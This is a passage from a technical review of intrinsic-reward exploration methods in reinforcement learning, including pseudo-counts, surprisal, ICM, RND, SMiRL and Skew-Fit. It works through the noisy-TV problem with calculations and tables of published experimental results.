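A pseudo-count doesn't require frames to repeat exactly, so a bonus based on it may fade where one based on an exact count doesn't. The following calculation, which is original to this report, uses the simplest density model for images. The model keeps a separate tally of the eight grey levels at each of the 1,764 pixel positions, and multiplies the probabilities of the pixels to get the probability of a frame. Suppose it has trained only on n frames of static.

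1. At each position, each grey level has appeared about n/8 times, so the model gives it a probability of 1/8.
2. Training on one more frame raises the probability of the level that appeared there to (n/8 + 1)/(n + 1). This is (n + 8)/(n + 1) times the old value, and for large n the logarithm of that factor is about 7/n.
3. The log-probability of the whole frame therefore rises by 1,764 × 7/n. The prediction gain is about 12,348/n.
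4. The approximate pseudo-count is 1/(e^PG − 1), which is 0.4 after 10,000 frames, 7.6 after 100,000 and 80 after a million.

The pseudo-count reaches 1 only after about 17,800 frames. It then grows by roughly one every 12,000 frames, so the bonus 1/√N̂ is about 111/√n after n frames. An ordinary state's bonus drops to 0.1 after 100 visits, whereas the bonus for static takes 1.2 million frames to drop that far. Bellemare and colleagues trained their agents for 100 million frames and more, so an agent could in principle stop seeking out static well before the end of training.

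The bonus fades because the model learns the statistics of static, which are the same in every frame. It has to learn seven free probabilities at each of 1,764 positions, which is why their product, 12,348, appears in the prediction gain. A model with one tally for the whole image has only seven probabilities to learn, so its prediction gain is about 7/n. After 10,000 frames its pseudo-count is about 1,400, compared with 0.4 for the model with separate probabilities at each position.

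Context tree switching, the model that Bellemare and colleagues used, probably learns static more slowly than a model that treats pixels as independent, because its predictors also use neighbouring pixels. Four neighbours with eight grey levels each have 4,096 combinations, and a predictor that kept a separate tally for each combination would need about 4,096 times as many frames. Context tree switching also gives weight to predictions that ignore the neighbours, which should make the delay much shorter.

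A density model that treats pixels as independent does almost as badly with noise that repeats. If the ten pictures on the TV are frozen frames of static, the prediction gain is about 8,600/n, because the model tallies each pixel separately and can't represent that the pixels come in ten fixed combinations. A model that recognised the pictures would give each a pseudo-count of about n/10. Pseudo-counts therefore depend on the density model as much as on the noise.

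The table shows what happens to each reward as the agent keeps watching.

| Reward | TV with ten pictures | Static |
|---|---|---|
| Exact count, 1/√N | Fades as √(10/n) | Never fades |
| Pseudo-count, 1/√N̂ | Fades, at a speed that depends on the density model | Fades slowly, as 111/√n with independent pixels |
| Surprisal, density model | Stays at 2.3 nats or more | Stays at 3,668 nats or more |
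| Surprisal, forward model | Stays at 2.3 nats | Stays at 3,668 nats |
| KL term of an idealised VAE | Stays at 2.3 nats or more | Can fall to almost zero |
| RND | Fades | Can stay high |

The row on the KL term is for an idealised VAE, which uses its code to identify which of the ten pictures is on the screen. This adds ln 10 nats to the KL term. With static, the code could describe individual pixels, but each nat of such detail adds one nat to the KL term and reduces the reconstruction term by at most one, so the VAE gains nothing. It can instead use the code to signal "static" and let the decoder give every grey level the same probability. A bonus based on the KL term alone might therefore fail to hold the agent's attention on static but still hold it on a TV with a few fixed pictures. A real VAE could behave differently, for example if its decoder assumes less pixel noise than the static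 contains. Klissarov and colleagues ran tests with randomness but don't specify the noise, so their results don't settle the question.

RND should be safe from the ten pictures. As Burda and colleagues point out, its network predicts a fixed function of the current frame, so the same picture always has the same right answer. But static produces a new picture each time, and the network's error stays low only if it generalises well from one frame of static to the next. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) suggests that RND isn't immune to noise. In that study, an agent carried a TV through a 3D maze and could watch it at any time. Of the moments in an episode that the researchers examined, those with the noisy TV earned the highest RND bonus.

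### A television in a real maze

To test the thought experiment, Burda and colleagues built a 3D maze with nine rooms and started the agent in the room furthest from the goal. At each step the agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees to either side or do nothing. It received an extrinsic reward of 1 at the goal and none elsewhere. An agent with no bonus did not find the goal in any trial, but one that received a bonus for a forward model's prediction errors typically learned to reach it every time.

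The researchers then put a TV in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. They tried two forward models. One predicted the output of a fixed random network, and the other predicted learned features that help identify which action the agent took. The TV drastically slowed learning with both, but some agents reached the goal consistently after enough training.

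So the TV in this experiment delayed some agents for a long time but didn't trap them permanently. This doesn't contradict the entropy calculation, which shows only that the TV keeps producing intrinsic reward. An agent that still takes some random actions can reach the goal by chance, and the extrinsic reward can then compete with the intrinsic reward from the TV if β is small enough.

Burda and colleagues designed this maze because they had not seen the problem in their experiments on games, which included 48 Atari games and *Super Mario Bros.* Those games probably contain few sources of randomness that an agent can trigger at any time.

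Savinov and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison of repeating and non-repeating noise. Their agent searched randomly generated mazes and earned 10 points each time it reached the goal within a time limit. The lower right quarter of its view showed noise. In some versions, the noise was a set of 3, 10 or 30 animal photographs, and an extra action switched to one at random. In others, it was static that changed either at every step or only when the agent took the extra action. All agents learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The last column shows results for an agent that received a bonus for visiting new squares of the map, calculated from its true position. Each score is an average over 30 runs.

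| Screen | PPO, no bonus | PPO with ICM | PPO with position bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 23.8 | 56.7 |
| 3 pictures, on request | 11.5 | 10.0 | 37.7 |
| 10 pictures, on request | 10.9 | 10.5 | 37.1 |
| 30 pictures, on request | 8.5 | 6.9 | 37.4 |
| Static, on request | 9.8 | 7.6 | 39.3 |
| Static, at every step | 11.6 | 7.7 | 38.8 |

The screen more than halved the score of plain PPO, which has no novelty bonus to attract it to the screen. The screen also hides a quarter of the view and feeds irrelevant input to the agent's network, and this alone seems to do a lot of damage. A fair measure of the attraction is therefore how much lower ICM scores than plain PPO. The gap was 12% without a screen, 4% with ten pictures, 19% with thirty, and 22% with static on request. This fits the theory loosely, since the entropy of each switch rises from 1.1 nats with three pictures to 3.4 with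 thirty and is far higher for static.

The largest gap, 34%, appeared with static that changed at every step. The agent could not get more of this noise by moving or pressing anything, so attraction can't explain the gap. More likely, noise in the bonus hid the differences between new and familiar places.

The position bonus led to about the same score with every kind of noise, as expected of a count that ignores the screen. The bonus relies on coordinates that an agent normally doesn't have.

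### Noise in a place and noise on demand

Noise can attract an agent only if the agent can get more of it through its choices. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) distinguishes noise that occurs only in certain states from noise that the agent causes. An agent earns intrinsic reward from a flickering screen on a wall only while it can see the screen, so it must first find the room with the screen. If the agent has a remote control that produces noise, it can earn this reward anywhere, from the first step of training.

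Hou and colleagues compared the two in a 3D maze with three rooms. In one version, a wall of the middle room showed new random pixels at every step. In the other, the idle action replaced the agent's view with a random CIFAR-10 photograph. Agents using the established methods they tested explored less of the maze in both versions than they did without noise, and the drop was larger in the idle-action version.

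They also tested a car that has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley. An added action froze the car and returned random numbers in place of its position and speed. The agent with a bonus like ICM's covered 91% of the possible combinations of position and speed without this action and 13% with it. RND's coverage fell from 46% to 28%. These are averages over only five runs, and the test is harsh because the car doesn't move on any step that the agent spends on the noise. The idle action in the maze has the same effect. In such experiments the noise stops the agent from exploring, so it does more harm than a screen that the agent can watch while walking past.

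### Unpredictability without randomness

Burda and colleagues note that partial observability, a model that is too simple or a poor learning algorithm can hold an agent's attention exactly as noise does, even when the environment isn't random.

Partial observability means that the agent's observation leaves out something that determines what happens next. For example, a traffic light might change exactly every 40 steps. If the forward model receives only the current frame, it has no information about how long the light has been red, so its best prediction is a change with probability 1/40 at every step. The agent then receives an average reward of 0.12 nats per step, or 4.7 per change, for as long as it stands at the crossing. A model with a memory of the last 40 frames could reduce this reward to zero. Burda and colleagues gave their networks the last four frames, enough to show which way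 an object is moving but not to time the light.

In a sense, the noise in all these simulated mazes is predictable. Computers normally generate random numbers with a deterministic formula, so a model that knew the formula and its current state could predict every frame of static. But no forward model can work these out from the images. In practice, then, whether noise counts as aleatoric depends on what the model receives and what it can learn.

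When a model is too simple to match the true distribution, the KL term never reaches zero, and the average surprisal levels off at the entropy plus the smallest KL divergence the model can achieve. This can change which noise attracts the agent most. Many forward models predict one image and use the squared error as the reward, which amounts to assuming a normal distribution with a fixed variance. Suppose pixels range from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a screen of 42 by 42 pixels turns entirely black or entirely white at random. The best prediction is mid-grey, and the squared error is 0.25 per pixel, or 441 for the frame. Mid-grey is also the best prediction for static with eight grey levels, but the error is only 189. The agent therefore gets more than twice as much reward from the flashing screen, even though its entropy is only 0.69 nats and that of the static is 3,668.

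Burda and colleagues found that forward models trained on raw pixels worked badly in every environment they compared. They suspect that small, irrelevant details accounted for most of the prediction error. Predicting compact features of the image worked better, though features from a VAE may still contain some of the noise.

Savinov and colleagues observed the problem in mazes with no added TV. The standard actions included firing a weapon, and their ICM agent learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition, since each shot changed the picture in ways the forward model predicted badly. Without any extrinsic reward, this agent scored 72 on a measure of area covered, while an agent with no bonus scored 191. Removing the weapon hardly helped, as the ICM agent then scored 87 and the agent with no bonus scored 217. Videos showed the ICM agent lingering near walls with varied textures, where, the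 researchers suggest, a small movement changes most of the view.

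## What if the agent spreads its visits evenly, or avoids surprise?

A learned state density has uses other than a novelty bonus. A designer can use it to train a policy that visits every state about equally often and keeps doing so after training ends. Static attracts this agent even more strongly than it attracts an ordinary novelty seeker. The designer can also reverse the sign of surprisal, so that the agent earns reward for visiting familiar states. That agent avoids static but may have no reason to move.

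### Matching a target distribution

Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, start from a target distribution p*(s), which sets how often the agent should be in each state. If ρ(s) is how often the agent is actually there, minimising KL(ρ‖p*) amounts to maximising the average of

r(s) = log p*(s) − log ρ(s)

The reward is positive in states the agent visits too rarely and negative in states it visits too often. In the earlier house example, the agent spent 80% of its time in the corridor, 19.9% in the kitchen and 0.1% in the cellar. If the target is a third of the time in each room, the rewards are −0.88, 0.52 and 5.81. All three are zero once the visits match the target.

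With a uniform target, this reward is surprisal minus a constant, and its average is highest when the entropy of the agent's visits is highest. Surprisal can persist even when a state is familiar, which makes it a poor novelty bonus. That persistence is useful here because the agent again earns extra reward for visiting a state it has neglected, however familiar that state is.

The reward depends on the policy, so the agent can oscillate. If it rushes to the cellar, the density model soon assigns a high density to the cellar and a low one to the corridor, and the agent rushes back. Lee and colleagues observed this in a small grid. To fix it, they fit the density model to the states from all past policies and keep those policies. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one of them at random, so that together they cover the states.

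In their robot experiments, Lee and colleagues use a VAE as the density model, with lists of positions, velocities and orientations as input rather than images. In the main test, a simulated robot arm practised with a block on a table for a million steps. The target distribution was uniform over the block's positions on the table, with low probability for states where the block had fallen off. The arm then had to move the block to a hidden goal position. They report a success rate 20% higher than the next best method's, and the agent needed only a quarter as many episodes to match ICM, the forward-model bonus. Without the averaging over past policies, it did only about as well as ICM. They conclude that the averaging mattered most and the choice of a VAE less.

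### Practising rare goals

Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, spread the agent's goals instead of rewarding rare states directly. The agent learns to reach whatever state it receives as a goal, and a generative model q proposes the goals. Each round has three steps:

1. The model proposes goals, and the agent tries to reach them.
2. Each state visited along the way gets the weight q(s)^α, where α is negative, so improbable states count for more.
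3. The model trains on the weighted states and proposes more varied goals in the next round.

In the house, α = −1 gives each room a third of the total weight. With α = −0.5, the cellar's share rises from 0.1% to 2.3%, and repeated rounds increase it further. Pong and colleagues prove that the goals become uniform over the reachable states if the model and the policy meet certain conditions. The model's density can be inexact, as long as its logarithm is positively correlated with that of the true density and α is close enough to zero. A VAE that gives high likelihood to simple but rare images could still fail the correlation requirement.

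For camera images, a single β-VAE, a VAE with an adjustable weight on its KL term, compresses the images, generates the goals and measures how close the agent has come to them. Its encoder has a fixed variance to keep the estimated likelihoods from collapsing to zero, because raising tiny likelihoods to a negative power would give a few images nearly all the weight.

With Skew-Fit, a real robot arm learned to open a door without any reward for opening it. It opened the door occasionally after three hours and almost always after five and a half, and it reached a 95% success rate. Without Skew-Fit's reweighting, the same system only began to open the door after five hours. In simulation, the model without reweighting kept generating pictures of a closed door, so the arm had little reason to practise opening it.

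### An even spread gives noise a large share

Spreading visits evenly over places is different from spreading them over observations. Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, show this for environments in which every observation reveals which state produced it. The entropy of the observations then splits into two parts:

H(o) = average over states of H(o|s) + H(s)

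The first part is the noise within each state, and H(s) is the spread over states. An agent that maximises H(o) and could divide its time freely would spend a share proportional to e^h in a state with noise entropy h. Suppose nine rooms of a maze look the same on every visit, and a tenth has a TV that shows one of ten equally likely pictures. The weight e^h is 1 for each quiet room and 10 for the TV room, so the agent spends 53% of its time with the TV. If the TV instead shows static, with 3,668 nats of entropy per frame, the share is practically 100%.

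Fickinger and colleagues use this formula to explain why an agent using RND, the bonus based on copying a fixed random network, stays near noise. That is only an approximation, because RND's bonus fades for a few repeating pictures.

Skew-Fit has the same weakness in principle. With α = −1 and an accurate density model, each frame of static would get an enormous weight, so nearly every goal would be a picture of static. The agent could get closest to such a goal by standing in front of the TV. A real VAE's estimates would be less extreme. The robot tasks contained no such noise, so their results don't show what would happen.

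State marginal matching can avoid the problem if the density covers only the agent's position, since each room then gets a tenth of the visits whatever is on the screen. A suitable target over images would also work in theory. Suppose the target gives all frames of static together a probability of 0.1, and the agent spends half its time watching them. For a single frame, log p* and log ρ both contain the same −3,668 nats, which cancel, leaving a reward of ln(0.1/0.5), or −1.6. The agent should therefore leave. But the designer has to know in advance what the noise looks like, and the density model has to be extremely accurate. A 1% error in its log-probability for static is 37 nats, which would far outweigh the reward.

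Lee and colleagues tested their method on a different kind of "noisy TV", a grid of two crossing hallways where moves from the intersection had unusually random outcomes. Their agent still spread its visits evenly, while agents with count-based or forward-model bonuses favoured the intersection. The randomness only affected which of a few familiar cells came next, so the result doesn't show how the method would handle static.

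Later work treats the weakness as inherent in the objective. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (2026) acknowledges that its method is not well suited to noisy-TV problems. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) describes noisy regions as a reliable source of novelty whether the agent uses visit counts or density models. That claim is too broad for exact counts, because their bonus fades when the noise repeats.

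But an agent that spreads its visits evenly can prefer noise to a useful observation, even when the noise repeats. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) construct a three-state environment in which one action reveals an unknown fact about how the environment works. Every policy that maximises the entropy of state visits in the least favourable version of the environment instead goes to a random state that reveals nothing, and stays there. Checking the fact adds little variety because the answer is always the same.

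In the other example, an agent can either find out whether an alarm will ever ring or play with a display of random digits and colours. The display has only four possible outputs, yet for any task of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises a particular count bonus plays with it. The bonus fades, but the display still gives a larger bonus than the alarm does. These results concern ideal policies, and a learning agent might gather useful information before it settles on one.

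### Rewarding the familiar

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, reverse the sign. SMiRL stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, and its reward is

r(s) = log p(s)

where p is a density model fitted only to the states of the current episode. The agent earns most in states like those it has just been in. Because p changes at every step, the policy also receives the model's parameters and the step number as inputs. This lets it learn to accept surprise now for a more predictable future.

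The method is meant for unstable environments, where conditions worsen unless the agent acts. In *Tetris*, blocks keep falling, so a neglected board keeps changing into new configurations, while an agent that clears rows keeps seeing a nearly empty board. After 3,000 rounds of training without any game reward, SMiRL played almost perfectly and no longer lost, matching an agent trained on the true reward. Agents trained with ICM and RND created increasingly varied piles of blocks, and their scores got worse. In two scenarios from the game *Doom*, SMiRL learned to dodge fireballs. Simulated humanoids learned to brace themselves at the edge of a cliff and to keep their balance on a pedestal while objects hit them.

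For several tasks, the researchers added a VAE, which trains on data from all episodes because one episode isn't enough. The agent fits a simple normal distribution to the VAE's codes from the current episode, and the reward is the log-density of the new code under that distribution. The VAE therefore supplies the features but not the density. Learning became faster in one *Doom* scenario and in the cliff and treadmill tasks.

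Berseth and colleagues also measured each environment's instability by comparing the entropy of the states that different agents visit. In *Tetris*, RND's entropy was only 1.5 above that of a random policy, while SMiRL's was 11.9 below it. In the Atari game *Berzerk*, RND's was 17.2 above and SMiRL's only 2.9 below. They therefore expect SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games, where little changes unless the agent acts.

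### The empty room

Static does not attract an agent that avoids surprise. A frame of static earns about −3,668 nats or less, while a blank wall earns close to zero once the episode's model has learned it. The agent therefore turns away from the TV, or switches it off if it can. But it may then stay at the blank wall as persistently as a novelty-seeking agent stays at the TV. This is the dark-room problem, in which an agent that only avoids surprise can satisfy its objective by staying somewhere empty.

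Fickinger and colleagues saw this problem when they tested SMiRL in grid worlds with four rooms, some empty and some with lights that changed colour at random. The agent faced the wall or stayed in the empty rooms. Berseth and colleagues, who introduced SMiRL, say it may find trivial solutions in static environments.

Karl Friston, whose theory of the brain inspired SMiRL, and his colleagues have answered the objection. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) describes their answer as relying on prior expectations that each kind of organism has. An animal that expects to eat would find a long stay in an empty room surprising. SMiRL's density model starts afresh in each episode, so it has no such expectations.

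A designer can, however, start the model with examples of the states the agent should reach. Berseth and colleagues started it with pictures of a desired *Tetris* board, and the agent then arranged its blocks to resemble them. When a humanoid was learning to walk, they started its model with eight recordings of walking, which sped up learning and reduced falls. Such examples make the empty room less attractive, but only because the designer has already described where the agent should be.

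### Combining the two drives

An agent can seek novelty and avoid surprise at the same time because the two can be measured against different histories. A room may be new compared with all of training and still become predictable within an episode. In the game *HauntedHouse*, the agent has to find randomly placed doors to reach a room that its pursuers can't enter. With SMiRL alone, the agent didn't explore enough to reach it. With an added count bonus, the agent reached the room, experiencing more surprise early on but much less later. A novelty bonus also improved the humanoid's gait on the treadmill, but made no difference on the cliff or the pedestal.

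#### Two policies taking turns

In Adversarial Surprise, the method of Fickinger and colleagues, two policies called Explore and Control take turns controlling the same agent. Control is rewarded for low surprise during its turn. Explore receives the negative of the reward Control then gets, so it has to leave the agent somewhere from which Control can't easily get back to low surprise. Leading the agent to static therefore earns Explore little if Control can walk away from it.

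If Control can always reach one of the least noisy states in exactly T steps, the agent provably comes within T steps of every state eventually. That assumption is strong. Explore would still earn reward from a TV that Control can't escape during its turn.

In the four-room worlds, the agent visited every room during training, while noise distracted RND. Control first learned to go to an empty room, and Explore learned to go back to the noisy one. Control then learned to lock the door between the two rooms.

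#### Choosing a direction

*A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) trains one component of a policy to maximise surprise and another to minimise it, for use when the environment's randomness is unknown. The agent alternates between them on a fixed schedule.

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent choose at the start of each episode. The choice depends on how far each direction moves the entropy H of the visited states away from that of a random agent:

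f = |H − H_random| / H_random

If a random agent's entropy is 10, and seeking surprise raises it to 14 while avoiding surprise lowers it to 9, the scores are 0.4 for seeking and 0.1 for avoiding, so the agent will mostly seek surprise. The agent sought surprise in a static maze, where it found the goal, and learned to avoid surprise in *Tetris*, where it survived.

The choice can also be wrong for the task. In *Butterflies*, the agent earns points for catching butterflies that move at random, and each catch makes the scene more predictable. On a large map, the agent chose to avoid surprise and caught more than half of them. On a small map, a random agent already caught most of the butterflies, so the agent could change the entropy as much by dodging them as by catching them, and it learned to dodge them. The score f is also the same whether the entropy comes from new rooms or from a TV, so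 an agent with a remote control might choose to seek surprise and watch static.

Results also depend on the implementation. In the Atari game *Freeway*, surprise avoidance did best of the methods Fickinger and colleagues compared, but it scored zero in Hugessen and colleagues' experiments. The two teams used different learning algorithms and their setups also differed in other ways, and the results don't show which difference mattered.

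#### One reward for both

Furutanpey and Dustdar object that switching changes the agent's reward even when the environment stays the same, so the values it has learned become outdated. Hugessen and colleagues partly address this by giving the policy the current direction as an input. Furutanpey and Dustdar's alternative, PRIME, uses a single reward, which is an estimate of information gain minus a penalty for random outcomes. The first term dominates while the agent still has something to learn. As that term shrinks, the penalty favours predictable actions. Their experiments estimated information gain from visit counts.

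The PRIME experiments used small versions of the maze and *Butterflies*, with 15 runs per method. Disagreement is the bonus based on differences between several forward models. The maze column shows the highest success rate during training, averaged over runs.

| Method | Butterflies caught per episode | Peak success in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 0.01 |
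| Disagreement | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| RND | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 0.79 |

SMiRL failed in the maze, and disagreement did worse than random movement in *Butterflies*. PRIME handled both tasks, but so did RND, which only seeks novelty, so these tasks don't show that an agent needs both drives. PRIME's success in the maze also fell to 0.04 by the end of training, when little was left to learn. Furutanpey and Dustdar leave a direct comparison with the switching methods to later work.

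## Can the agent ignore noise by choosing what it models?

An agent that avoids surprise turns away from static, but it may also stop exploring. To keep the bonus for new things, a designer can instead change what the agent's model receives or what it has to predict. This is meant to remove noise from the reward while still rewarding the agent for finding new rooms.

### Features that reveal the action

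*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* introduced the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) to help an agent ignore noise by choosing what it models. The paper divides changes in the agent's view into three groups. The agent causes some of them, for example by turning its head. Others are outside its control but still affect it, such as the movement of a car with another driver. The rest are outside its control and don't affect it, such as leaves moving in the wind. Good features would capture the first two groups and leave out the third.

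ICM learns its features from the agent's actions, using three networks:

- The encoder turns each frame s into a list of 288 numbers, φ(s).
- The inverse model receives φ(s) and φ(s′) for two consecutive frames and guesses which action the agent took between them.
- The forward model receives φ(s) and the action, and predicts φ(s′).

The reward is the forward model's squared error, multiplied by a scaling factor η:

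r = (η/2)·‖prediction − φ(s′)‖²

The leaves move the same way whatever the agent does, so they don't help the inverse model predict the agent's action, and training doesn't push the encoder to represent them. The same is often true of the car. If its driver ignores the agent, the car's movements don't help predict the agent's action either, and the encoder may leave out the car along with the leaves.

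The researchers tested ICM on a *Doom* map with nine rooms, where the agent started 270 steps from the goal. They replaced 40% of the image with white noise that the agent couldn't influence, and ICM still got a perfect score. A version that predicted pixels had solved the task without the noise but did much worse with it. This is good evidence for the idea, although each method had only three runs.

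ICM did less well when Savinov and colleagues showed static in a quarter of the view at every step, scoring 34% below an agent with no bonus. This may be partly because the inverse model often learns little. In *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Ermolov and Sebe (2020) trained one on frames from Montezuma's Revenge, and it predicted the right action about 15% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. Such a weak signal may not be enough to shape the features.

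### Why a remote control defeats the filter

Suppose the TV shows one of ten pictures and switches to a random one whenever the agent presses a button. A changed picture is the best evidence that the agent pressed the button, so the encoder has to represent which picture is on the screen. If two pictures had the same features, the inverse model could not detect a switch between them.

The forward model, however, can't predict which picture comes next. Say the encoder uses ten numbers, with a 1 for the current picture and a 0 for each of the others. The best prediction after a press is 0.1 for every number, and the squared error is

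0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9

The agent therefore earns 0.45η for every press, however long the forward model trains, and nothing for a predictable step. Training on actions removes the leaves from what the agent models, but not the noise that the agent can produce at will.

If static appears only when the agent presses the button, a single number for "static" or "no static" would be enough to recover the action, and the forward model could predict that number perfectly. But training doesn't force the encoder to discard the remaining detail. Action-triggered noise does hold such agents back, as Burda and colleagues showed with a TV in a nine-room maze.

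### Pixels, random features or a VAE?

Burda and colleagues compared ICM's inverse-dynamics features with three other targets for the forward model to predict: raw pixels, random features, and the codes of a VAE trained on the agent's frames as they arrive. The random features are the outputs of a network that keeps its random initial weights.

They judged the features by three criteria. Compact features consist of few numbers and leave out irrelevant detail. Sufficient features contain all the important information. Stable features don't change during training.

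| Features | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| Inverse-dynamics | Yes | Maybe | No |
| VAE | Yes | Yes | No |

Stability matters because the forward model has to predict codes that change during training. Suppose the VAE's code for a corridor is 1.0, and the forward model has learned to predict it. If further training moves the code to 1.5, the squared error rises from 0 to 0.25, and the agent receives a bonus for a corridor that hasn't changed.

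The researchers then trained agents on eight Atari games and *Super Mario Bros.* with no extrinsic reward, using the game score only for evaluation. Pixels did badly throughout. VAE features did no better than random or inverse-dynamics features and were somewhat unstable, so the researchers left them out of the larger experiments. Across 48 Atari games, inverse-dynamics features beat random features in 55%, which is close to a tie.

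Learned features had a clearer advantage when agents moved to a new level of *Super Mario Bros.* with a different colour scheme. Experience from the first level helped the agent with inverse-dynamics features, but not the one with random features.

These results don't show which features ignore noise best. The games contained little noise that an agent could trigger, and the score doesn't measure exploration directly. The result for VAEs applies only to a VAE that keeps training.

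### A VAE trained in advance

Lehuger and Crosby (2021), in *Fixed β-VAE Encoding for Curious Exploration in Sparse Reward 3D Environments*, removed the instability by training the VAE first and then freezing it. They used Animal-AI, a simulated 3D arena with tasks based on animal experiments. Before training the agent, they placed it at random positions in the arena to collect 60,000 images. They trained a β-VAE on these images, with a tenfold weight on the KL term, and used its 32-number codes as features for a forward model.

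The agents had to walk around transparent walls to reach food, which often meant moving away from it at first. After 2.5 million steps, the researchers measured the share of tasks each agent solved in the training arenas and in a separate test set.

| Features | Training arenas | Test arenas |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed β-VAE | 93.6% | 46.2% |
| Inverse-dynamics | 87.1% | 38.2% |
| Random | 55.9% | 29.1% |

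Fixed VAE features also did best on the Atari game Breakout, where a VAE that kept training gave very unstable results. So VAE features probably did poorly in the earlier comparison largely because the VAE kept training.

However, a frozen VAE is useful only if its training images resemble what the agent will see later. An agent that moves randomly in Breakout sees little of the game, so Lehuger and Crosby trained the VAE on frames from an agent that could already play. In a game with rooms that are hard to reach, collecting the images would require solving the exploration problem first.

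Freezing also doesn't filter out noise. A VAE learns to reconstruct the whole image, so if the training images include a TV, the VAE's codes will probably describe what is on the screen.

### Random network distillation

RND, introduced by Burda and colleagues, changes the prediction task instead of the features. It uses two networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns an observation x into a list of numbers f(x). The predictor network trains on the agent's observations to produce the same numbers. The reward is the squared difference between the two outputs:

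r = ‖predictor(x) − f(x)‖²

The numbers f(x) have no meaning in themselves and only give the predictor something to learn about each observation. As a check, the researchers trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, using many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. The error on new images of that digit was lower when the training set contained more examples of it.

Burda and colleagues list four reasons why any prediction can be wrong:

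1. The model has seen too few similar examples.
2. The right answer is random.
3. The model lacks necessary information or is too simple to represent the answer.
4. Training has failed to find the best version of the model.

Of the four sources of prediction error, only a lack of examples indicates novelty. A forward model is affected by all four, and randomness in the target causes the noisy-TV problem. RND removes this randomness because its target, f(x), is always the same for the same x. It also avoids errors from missing information or an overly simple model, because the target depends only on x and the designer can choose a predictor able to represent it.

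Training failures remain, and RND depends on training being imperfect. An ideal training procedure could recover the target network exactly. The predictor would then match the target on every observation, including those from rooms the agent had never entered, and the bonus would be zero everywhere. The test with digits suggests that ordinary training doesn't generalise this far.

#### Results on hard games

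Burda and colleagues also changed how the agent adds up its rewards. The return from the game's reward stops at "game over", but the return from the bonus continues into the next game. Otherwise, an agent about to attempt a dangerous jump towards a new room would treat death as the end of all future bonuses. The agent estimates the two returns separately and adds them.

To isolate the effect of the prediction task, they built a second agent whose predictor received the current observation and action and predicted the target network's output for the next observation. This predictor is a forward model with random features. Everything else stayed the same. The table gives the average scores at the end of training.

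| Game | No bonus | Forward-model bonus | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, the best RND agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level and occasionally completed the level. Bellemare and colleagues' pseudo-count agent had found 15 rooms. But the bonus doesn't account for the whole difference. The RND agent scored 2,497 even without a bonus, and most of the RND experiments used about two billion frames, roughly twenty times as many as the main pseudo-count experiments.

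On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the forward-model bonus ended up walking back and forth between two rooms. The game used sticky actions, which sometimes repeat the previous action, so the forward model couldn't predict at the edge of a room whether the next step would take the agent across. This randomness acted as a noisy TV, even though nobody had added one to the game.

A short calculation shows why the agent preferred the edge, although sticky actions add randomness everywhere. Suppose an action fails with probability 1/4, and the features of the two possible next frames are a distance D apart. The best prediction has an average squared error of

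1/4 × 3/4 × D² = 0.19·D²

D is small in the middle of a room, where the two frames differ only by a small shift in the character's position, and large at the edge, where they show different rooms. RND doesn't have this problem because its predictor receives the frame that actually appeared.

RND has other weaknesses. After collecting the rewards it could reliably reach, the agent often kept interacting with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that these dangerous states are rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach. The agent also rarely learned to save keys for the two doors at the end of the level, since using a key earlier gave an immediate reward.

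#### Static is still a new input

RND's bonus for static falls only if what the predictor learns from old frames also applies to new ones, and how soon that happens depends on the target. In the simplest case, f(x) is a single weighted sum of the 1,764 pixels in a 42-by-42 frame, and the predictor fits its weights exactly to the frames it has seen. After 882 frames of static, its average squared error on a new frame has fallen by about half. After 1,764 frames, the predictor has recovered every weight and the error is zero. The bonus then disappears for static, but also for every unexplored room, because the same weights apply there.

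A real target network is far more complicated, so these numbers don't carry over, but the trade-off does, at least in part. When a predictor generalises widely, the reward for static fades sooner, but the reward for new rooms is also smaller.

### Keeping the bonus alive

Two later methods address the way RND's bonus fades. *Self-supervised network distillation* (Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš, 2023) argues that it fades too completely. A random target network gives similar outputs for similar frames, so it separates different rooms well but gives nearly the same output for all views within a room. The predictor soon learns these outputs, and small changes then earn the agent almost no bonus.

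The SND method trains the target network as well as the predictor. In one of its three versions, the target network receives pairs of frames with random noise added. Half of the pairs are two copies of the same frame, and training pulls their outputs together. The other pairs are different frames, and training pushes their outputs one unit apart. The predictor then has to learn a separate output for each distinct frame.

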